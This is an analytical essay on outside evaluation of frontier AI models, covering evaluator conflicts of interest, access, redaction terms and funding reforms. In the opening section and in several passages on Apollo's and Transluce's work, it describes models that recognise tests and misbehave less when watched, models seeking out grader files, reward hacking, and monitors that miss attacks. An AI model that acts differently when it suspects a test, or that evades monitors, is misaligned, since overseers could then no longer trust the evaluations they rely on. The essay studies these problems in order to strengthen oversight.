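Models' awareness that they are being evaluated has grown quickly. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), Apollo's chief executive, put the rate at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Hobbhahn also described models searching for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoning about what the grader wanted. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These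 figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend line, but a rate of 96% leaves few cases in which the model's behaviour is clearly unaffected.

If a model can suspect that it is being tested, a test can be much less likely to detect misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, a tester who ran 100 cases would almost certainly see some misbehaviour. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the overall rate of misbehaviour in testing drops to 0.4%, and the tester has a 67% chance of seeing none in 100 cases. The tester would need about 750 cases, instead of 29, to have a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once.

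This example is pessimistic, because a model can mention that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. It may also mistake real use for a test and behave well as a result. But Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it, so this awareness affects behaviour in at least some models.

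In its review of Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the model's awareness of being tested. METR thought this awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests and that similar misbehaviour might remain undetected. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to artificial tests of how models tend to behave and relied more on real incidents. That is sensible, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on companies for records of those incidents. Changing who pays the tester would not stop models from reacting to the test.

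### Why developers limit access

Apollo proposes addressing evaluation awareness through deeper access to models, including their internal workings. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has defended limits on what outside assessors see. It argues that details of design and training could help competitors, and details of safeguards could help attackers. Long assessments also take up supporting engineers' time. Anthropic likewise cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping some of its safety evidence from the public.

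The security worry is realistic because an evaluator that holds secrets from four rival companies is an obvious target. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Apollo Research replies that a third party can examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. Readers would then have to take that conclusion on trust, which makes the evaluator's independence more important. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but it thinks a specialist who works with several developers can build expertise that none of them has a commercial reason to develop.

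*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole system of outside testing because it moves the burden of proof away from the companies. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, a company benefits from every restriction that makes this harder. If the company instead had to show that the model was safe, a rushed test would count against the company.

Secrecy also explains only some of the restrictions. A tester with limited access to a model for three weeks learns little more about its design than one with the same access for three days. The extra time uses more of the developer's computing power and may delay the launch, so limits on testing time should be judged as commercial decisions.

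## Accenture as a paid evaluator at Anthropic

Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate its models, and the two companies also sell AI services together. Accenture therefore depends on Anthropic for business as well as access. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as one of the embedded evaluators it had promised earlier that month.

### What the two companies announced

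According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work and will red-team models, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) and test their safeguards. Accenture had owned Faculty only since March, and Accenture (2026) did not disclose what it paid.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to its staff. If Faculty gets that access, it could find problems that testing a finished model would miss, which would raise both *c*, the chance that a serious flaw is in scope, and *s*, the chance of finding it.

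Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) calls this a commitment, but Anthropic's word was "expect". Anthropic could also spend some of its $1 billion elsewhere, so Accenture's share is unknown. If Accenture received all of it, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Accenture could easily survive losing that revenue, though the loss might be harder for Faculty.

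Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading. Unless other news caused the rise, investors seem to have expected much more from the deal than the evaluation fees.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist.

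### How each tie could discourage a finding

The companies' other business together dates mainly from December 2025, when Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its Claude models and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, its coding agent. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "our largest ever deployment".

The companies also formed a joint business group and began developing products for banks, healthcare firms and public bodies. They agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design more of these products. Accenture confirmed that the deal runs for three years but would not discuss its finances (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). The two have since launched a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, and Accenture offers its clients "a ready-made bench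 of Claude experts".

| Tie | Finding it could discourage | What Accenture could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fees | Anthropic broke one of its own safety commitments | The evaluation contract |
| Accenture's own use of Claude Code | The coding agent oversteps its instructions or exposes private code | Time and money spent restricting or replacing a tool that its developers rely on |
| Client projects and joint products | An attacker can take over a Claude agent in a bank's systems | Sales, and the cost of repairing systems it has already delivered |

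These are incentives, and there is no public evidence that Accenture has held back a finding. Its own use of Claude Code gives it a reason to search hard for flaws, because one could harm Accenture. But Accenture would get most of the benefit of finding a flaw by telling Anthropic privately and waiting for a fix. Its use of Claude may therefore raise *s* while lowering *r*, the chance that a finding reaches the public.

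Even if Anthropic welcomed a harsh report and kept a promise to renew the contract, Accenture's clients could still read the report and cancel their projects.

Suppose an evaluator makes $20 million a year from evaluating a developer and $200 million from client projects that use the developer's models. If it publishes a serious finding, it has a 10% chance of losing the evaluation contract, and clients cut their projects by 5%. Its expected loss is $2 million from the contract plus $10 million from the projects. If a pooled fund took over the contract and guaranteed it, the expected loss would fall only from $12 million to $10 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the reform Anthropic says it would prefer might leave most of Accenture's conflict of interest in place.

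The conflict of interest is also stronger for some findings than for others. An insurer that uses Claude to check documents would care a great deal if Claude leaked customers' records, but it has little reason to cancel because the model gave a tester too much help with a biological weapon, unless that finding forces Anthropic to withdraw the model. Accenture's reports of no problems are therefore least convincing on safety in ordinary business use, even though that is the subject it knows best.

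### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions, the first of which contains several requirements.

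As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have published their contract or any results from Accenture's evaluations, so the table is based on their announcements.

| What the letter asks for | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI developer owns or governs the evaluator | Met |
| 1. No other significant commercial business with the developer | Not met |
| 1. No payment that depends on the findings | Cannot be judged |
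| 1. Full editorial control for the evaluator | Cannot be judged |
| 1. Evaluator discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest | The main ties are public, but any steps to mitigate them cannot be judged |
| 2. Several expert evaluators, free to say where they disagree | Several evaluators, but their freedom to disagree publicly cannot be judged |
| 3. Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with only narrow, temporary redactions | Not met so far for the terms; the rest cannot be judged |
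| 4. Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Cannot be judged |
| 5. Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Promised in part, but it is unclear whether Accenture has it |

The letter does not define "significant" business, but almost any definition would probably include a developer's largest deployment and a joint business group.

The letter does allow a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings and the evaluator can be confident of staying funded after an unflattering report. A binding five-year contract might provide that confidence, but an expectation of investing for five years does not if Anthropic can end the work at any time. So the payment that Anthropic apologised for may be acceptable under the letter, but the business partnership is not.

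The September announcement described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, whereas the letter asks for the access of senior staff who do similar risk assessments. Four weeks later, in October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, and listed Accenture separately among the other evaluators it was working with. This leaves it unclear whether Accenture has the same access as METR.

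Accenture is probably large enough to meet Anthropic's rule against financial dependence. The rule against operational dependence is harder to meet because Accenture's developers write software with Claude Code. Whether Accenture counts as independent may matter beyond this contract, because Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

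The people behind the letter have interests of their own. Some signatories work for organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, and the rule against other business would remove a large rival. Bak-Coleman also points to their personal links with the industry. Page Hedley, who signed the letter and runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. In his second article, Bak-Coleman objects that the Forum's detailed standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The objection is fair, but Accenture's joint products are no less of a conflict because of it.

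### What financial auditing forbids

Accountants have already been through a version of this. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding debts and losses in accounts that Andersen had approved. (Accenture, then called Andersen Consulting, had belonged to the same group as Arthur Andersen but broke away in 2000.)

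Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company while auditing it. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running the client's internal audit. The firm may sell some other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance.

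The ban was meant to address two problems. A firm that designs a client's accounting system and then audits the accounts has to report its own mistakes. And a firm that earns more from consulting than from auditing may not want to upset the managers who buy the consulting. Studies of audits from before the ban disagree about whether consulting fees made auditors more lenient, so the ban rests partly on the appearance of a conflict.

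Accenture's case differs from that of Enron, which bought consulting from its auditor. Accenture uses Anthropic's product and sells services built on it to other companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on business relationships fits this better. Under that rule, an auditor is not independent if it has a direct business relationship with its client, or a material indirect one, unless it is providing professional services to the client or buying from it as an ordinary customer. By that standard, Accenture's own use of Claude Code might be acceptable if it buys on normal terms, but the joint business group and the centre that both companies fund almost certainly would not be.

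Accenture could also end up checking its own work. If Faculty tested Claude's safeguards inside a product that Accenture had designed with Anthropic, any failure might be partly Accenture's fault.

Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. It also moved the hiring decision from the company's managers to its audit committee, but the company still pays for the audit. Pooled funding for AI evaluation would end direct payment by the developer but would not restrict the evaluator's other business with it. An evaluator in Accenture's position probably needs both reforms.

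### Reasons to use Accenture anyway

The best argument for using Accenture is its size. At the $500,000 per employee assumed earlier for METR's staff of 35, $200 million a year would pay for 400 evaluators, or 800 if Accenture added the same amount. Even if half of the money went on computing and offices, Accenture could examine far more than METR can. More people would raise *c* and *s*, but they would not raise *r* if the firm was reluctant to publish.

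Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, quotes Anthropic as saying that this knowledge "informs their safety approach". This is an advantage because a non-profit that mostly tests models in sandboxes will see few of the failures that arise inside a company's systems.

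But Accenture gets this knowledge from the same client work that creates the conflict. One compromise would be for Accenture to describe realistic failures and help build the tests, while an evaluator with no Claude business runs them and writes the report. Bak-Coleman describes a similar rule at two American heart associations, where an expert with ties to a company may join the discussion of a guideline but may not vote on recommendations that affect that company.

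It would also help if Faculty worked separately from the consultants who sell Claude projects, particularly if nobody at Faculty earned a bonus from those sales. Such separation is not enough under audit law, however. The Sarbanes-Oxley ban applies to the whole firm, so an accounting firm cannot avoid it by moving the consulting to another department.

Neither company relies only on the other. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one. If Claude became unpopular, Accenture could move some clients to OpenAI's models, though it would have to rebuild products and retrain staff. It therefore has less to lose from a harsh report than a firm that sold only Claude. But the OpenAI partnership also creates an opposite conflict, because a damaging report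 on Anthropic could bring work to Accenture's OpenAI practice. The heart associations count ties to a competitor as relevant for this reason. The two conflicts do not reliably cancel out, and readers cannot tell which is stronger without knowing how much Accenture earns from each partnership.

Anthropic also has other evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face in October. If these other evaluators study the same questions as Accenture, they may expose a lenient report. If another evaluator re-examined one in ten of Accenture's conclusions and recognised leniency half the time, outsiders would learn of at most 5% of lenient conclusions. The risk would deter Accenture only if its loss from exposure were more than 20 times its gain from leniency. If Anthropic instead gives each evaluator a separate subject, there will be no such check.

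A second evaluator must also be able to show readers why it disagrees. METR published its first results from inside Anthropic in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If METR ever contradicted Accenture, readers might not see enough evidence to decide which was right.

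## Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to tell readers that the company had redacted its best evidence. An embedded evaluator may see a great deal and still be unable to publish it, so the terms of these agreements matter to readers as much as the access does. METR's arrangement with Anthropic dates from October 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how AI models work internally).

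The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two sets of terms at OpenAI. The OpenAI terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
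| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

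### Who sets the questions

OpenAI decided the broad subjects of assessment before it chose the evaluators. In September it published four areas for outsiders to assess. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists among them OpenAI's safeguards and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately.

Within those areas, evaluators have some freedom. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether monitoring a model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

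METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run. Limiting METR to this run looks less self-serving than the limits that clients of CHECK tests described, because a company that wanted an easy test would probably not have offered its largest run.

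Goodfire's assignment is different because OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well find faults that OpenAI can fix, and it plans to publish some findings, but its work was not designed mainly to reassure outsiders.

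### Access, time and money

METR has six people at Anthropic with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo also has a team of six at OpenAI. Six people working full-time for four months would do about 500 days of work, while the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site.

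*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, describes other limits on that investigation. The team could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More time and better access should therefore raise *s*, the chance of finding an in-scope flaw.

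Transluce's pilot begins in early December. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers therefore won't have to rely on OpenAI to disclose gaps in the scope.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to exclude an inconvenient critic. Under CBEST, by contrast, the regulator approves the people on the bank's side.

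Like METR, Transluce is taking no payment, and OpenAI will cover only Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's usual policy is to offer outside assessors payment that does not depend on their results, though some decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Transluce still has a reason to avoid annoying OpenAI. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better access for the second.

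It is also unclear how these arrangements can end. Transluce's published terms set a length for the pilot but don't mention early termination by either side. Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement with evaluators, which is better than a pilot that expires. But as Gyges pointed out, Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access. An evaluator could presumably leave too. If it could also say why, it would have some power over the company, whose public credibility would suffer.

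### Who may redact or delay a report

METR's publication terms with Anthropic improved during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that Anthropic has no veto under the new terms. Anthropic still cut a lot from METR's November report under these terms.

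The new terms are not necessarily worse. Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had few secrets to reveal, whereas METR's later team saw far more. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company can avoid redactions by showing the evaluator nothing sensitive.

The grounds for redaction matter more. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That covered most of what readers needed, because METR was studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, and almost any good evidence on that would interest a competitor. Anthropic's formal right to redact is wider still, since it extends to any non-public information, which is what an embedded evaluator is there to see.

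METR published a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table helps, but METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. It also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A summary is a poor substitute for such ambiguous evidence, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

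In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not use its powers to remove this unwelcome conclusion, and METR published the disagreement.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but hard to enforce, since the same fact can be both embarrassing and sensitive. If Apollo found that a monitor misses half of a certain kind of attack, publishing the details could help an attacker, so OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to hide them even if its real motive was embarrassment. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which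 is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and has an oversight role. The committee will also get an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings.

Transluce is also under a much stricter restriction. It may not publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses, though it will have access to at least one. If it found that such a model behaved like the one OpenAI blames for most of the Hugging Face break-in, the chance that the finding reaches the reader (*r*) could be close to one for the committee and zero for the public.

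Companies also want time to repair flaws before evaluators publish them. OpenAI's September principles provide for this, and its November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". Such a delay is reasonable if it has a firm limit, as in the disclosure of software flaws. But AI developers release models so often that a report delayed by a few months could cover a model that few people still use. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's position in October, so any delay was short.

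### One failure under Apollo's terms

Apollo cannot publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor for internal AI agents stopped working for a week and nobody noticed. If OpenAI has not already approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the engineer. Apollo then asks OpenAI to attest to the failure and looks for evidence in the monitoring records it can see.

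| What happens | What Apollo can publish | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI attests | The failure, as OpenAI has confirmed it | The monitor failed, though OpenAI may have chosen mild wording |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds proof | The failure, with any evidence that OpenAI does not redact | The monitor failed, and OpenAI would not confirm it |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo finds no proof | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits the conclusions | Apollo heard something that it could not confirm |
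| The engineer never speaks, and Apollo finds nothing itself | Nothing about the failure | Nothing, because the report looks the same as if the monitor had worked |

When OpenAI declines to confirm a story and Apollo finds no proof, readers will struggle to judge whether the story is true. OpenAI might refuse because the story is true and embarrassing, because it is wrong, or because confirming it would reveal something confidential. How suspicious readers should be depends on how often OpenAI confirms true stories.

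As an invented example, suppose Apollo hears 100 such stories, of which 60 are true. A candid company attests to 40 of the true ones and declines the other 60 stories. If Apollo then proves half of the 20 true stories that were declined, 50 stories remain unresolved, and 10 of them (20%) are true. A secretive company attests to only 10 true stories. If Apollo again proves half of the other true stories, 65 remain unresolved, and 25 of them (38%) are true. This is why Apollo should publish how many attestations it asked for as well as how many OpenAI refused. A long run of refusals would be a bad sign, though a single refusal is not an admission.

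Requiring some confirmation is reasonable because engineers can be mistaken about systems they don't run, and a published rumour could damage the company unfairly. Apollo can also use a story it can't publish to decide where to look. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked. If only three people knew about the broken monitor, the company could probably guess who it was.

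### The dismissal of three researchers

Employees had a recent reason to worry about that. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three dispute this and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

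*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The article's three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. They see the dismissals as proof that companies will hide what they can when oversight is voluntary.

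OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the company has not published the evidence from its investigation. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule that was itself a bad one, or that OpenAI enforced too harshly.

The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Engineers are less likely to mention a broken monitor if they believe that talking to an evaluator might get them fired. Suppose five people know about the failure and each has a 20% chance of telling the evaluator. The evaluator then has a 67% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 23%. If, at that 5% rate, only two of the five are approved contacts and the others keep quiet, it falls to 10%.

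Approving contacts in advance might help with part of this problem, because an engineer on the list knows that the company has authorised the conversation. Korbak and OpenAI, by contrast, are still arguing over what his job allowed. The drawback is that the company chooses who is on the list. A better arrangement would let any employee talk to an evaluator about safety, with clear rules on which secrets to leave out and a promise from the company not to retaliate.

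### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the November programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, from which evaluators could learn a lot, including things nobody would think to tell them.

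The critics are right that the access is not employee-like. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo, which had argued in September that meaningful testing needed access equivalent to an employee's, describes its work as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

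OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

A comparison with OpenAI's earlier contracts supports part of this reply. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, an assessor needed written approval to publish its research. Confidential information included the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. Apollo and Transluce have now published many of their terms, and both can say when a restriction has affected their conclusions. This improves *r* even before they have published any findings.

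However, Transluce's terms still treat results from unreleased models as confidential, as the 2025 excerpts did. In August, METR had published detailed findings about agents in the Hugging Face attack, including some that ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Transluce has less freedom on this point than METR had then, although METR was investigating an attack that the public already knew about.

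Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme but say plainly that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair. OpenAI admitted these evaluators voluntarily, and a first phase can reasonably be smaller than what follows. But a company can call every limited programme a first phase, so the broader assessment that Transluce hopes to start in early 2027 will be a better test of the promise than OpenAI's statements in November.

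### What evaluators should publish

Even if evaluators had full access, readers could not draw conclusions about a model from that alone. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point. If a company announces that six evaluators have desks in its offices, readers learn that someone could have found a flaw, but not whether anyone looked in the right place or what they found.

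Charnock and colleagues set out what an evaluator's report should contain. They want evaluators to publish in detail at least every quarter, covering:

- the scope of the assessment
- the findings and the evidence for them
- important limitations and uncertainties
- any recommendations that the company has not yet acted on

They accept that the company should see the report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator should keep editorial control and say whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. A senior employee at the company should be formally accountable for the response, and the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved concerns should go to the board and, if nothing else works, to a government body.

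The paper appeared in September, before Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed these terms, so it is a useful standard for judging them. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection. Each will give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. Apollo calls its right to explain these conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. This covers much of what Charnock and colleagues want from an evaluator. The published terms include less of what they want from the company. For example, Transluce can take its concerns to a board committee, but its announcement does not mention any duty on OpenAI to publish a response.

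Meta-transparency also doesn't let readers check an evaluator's conclusions. If Apollo writes that a redaction weakened its conclusion, readers only learn to trust that conclusion less. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that this would help companies learn from each other's safety work and make it harder for them to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

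Cotra thinks that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this ideal, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The same was not true of METR's November assessment of Anthropic. For that assessment, METR had more people inside the company and more access to its systems, which gave it better evidence, but more of that evidence was secret.

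## Proposals to change who chooses and pays AI testers

Anthropic and OpenAI could have chosen not to invite outside testers, so METR, Apollo and Transluce got only the terms each company was willing to grant. Several proposals from 2026 would take some of these decisions away from developers by changing who picks the tester, who pays, what the contract must contain, or what a company may do to researchers it never hired.

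### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a policy memo from September 2026, proposes a federal intermediary between AI developers and auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each audit to a firm. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

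Suppose a developer joins before releasing a new model. It pays its fee to the clearinghouse, which picks an accredited firm with no conflicting business. A firm in Accenture's position would presumably not get an audit of Anthropic. The firm tests the model, and the clearinghouse pays the firm. If the developer dislikes the report, it can't punish the firm by hiring someone else next year, because the clearinghouse makes that choice too.

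The main gain would be a higher *r*, the chance that a finding reaches the reader, because the auditor would have less to lose by reporting it. Accreditation might also raise *s*, the chance of finding an in-scope flaw, if it tests skill better than ordinary penetration-testing certificates seem to.

Assigning testers does little by itself to raise *c*, the chance that a flaw is in scope. To raise it, the clearinghouse would need to approve the scope, as regulators do in bank tests. Someone should also repeat part of the auditors' work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

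The fee could also give the clearinghouse a reason to keep developers happy, perhaps by accrediting less demanding testing firms. If six large developers paid equal fees and could leave at any time, losing one would cost the clearinghouse a sixth of its income. Government oversight reduces this risk, as would requiring members to stay for several years.

### Companies that stay out

An opt-in scheme can't test companies that don't join, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have a seriously flawed system, and only 20 of them join, compared with 40 of the other 50. If the auditors catch 60% of the flawed systems among members, they find 12 of the 50 flawed systems.

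| | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with a clean report | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| Members with a serious finding | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| Companies that stayed out | 10 | 30 | 75% |

Across the whole market, the scheme finds 12 of 50 flaws, or 24%, which is no better than the weak test in the first section. But customers can also learn from who is missing from the membership list, because 75% of the companies that stayed out have a serious flaw. This is an advantage over secret tests, where customers learn almost nothing from a company's silence.

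The list is informative only if flawed companies are less likely to join. If sound and flawed companies joined at the same rate, a customer would learn nothing from a company's absence. A high fee could make the list less informative by keeping out small companies regardless of their safety. Scaling fees to company size would make the list more useful.

Developers that avoid audits could also lose sales to large customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. These measures would influence companies that sell to hospitals or ministries but have little effect on those that earn their money from consumer subscriptions.

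### Pooled funds and licensed verifiers

A pooled fund would be easier to set up than a new federal body. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need a track record in red teaming and strong security of their own. Having a non-profit in charge may also reduce the antitrust risk that competitors can face when they pool money.

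Such a fund removes the direct payment, so it should raise *r*. Conflicts like Accenture's would mostly remain, and a developer could still refuse access to an assessor it disliked.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* instead favours a market in which licensed private organisations would compete to verify that AI systems achieve the safety outcomes that the government requires. Developers would opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

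Legal clarity is probably a better reason to join than a badge. But it also makes a clean report worth more to the developer, who would presumably choose the verifier in a competitive market. A market of verifiers therefore needs stricter policing than a market for voluntary tests. In the earlier example of a lenient tester, leniency stopped being profitable once outsiders caught more than 4% of cases. If developers' desire for a pass raised the tester's gain from leniency fivefold, outsiders would have to catch more than 20%.

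The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle that covers independent verification along with transparency and whistleblowers.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, says more about what an audit should contain than about who should pay for it. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and its safety decisions. They would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They could choose their own measures and adjust the scope when new issues came up.

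This would raise *c* a great deal, because it would bring in failures of internal use such as the Hugging Face break-in.

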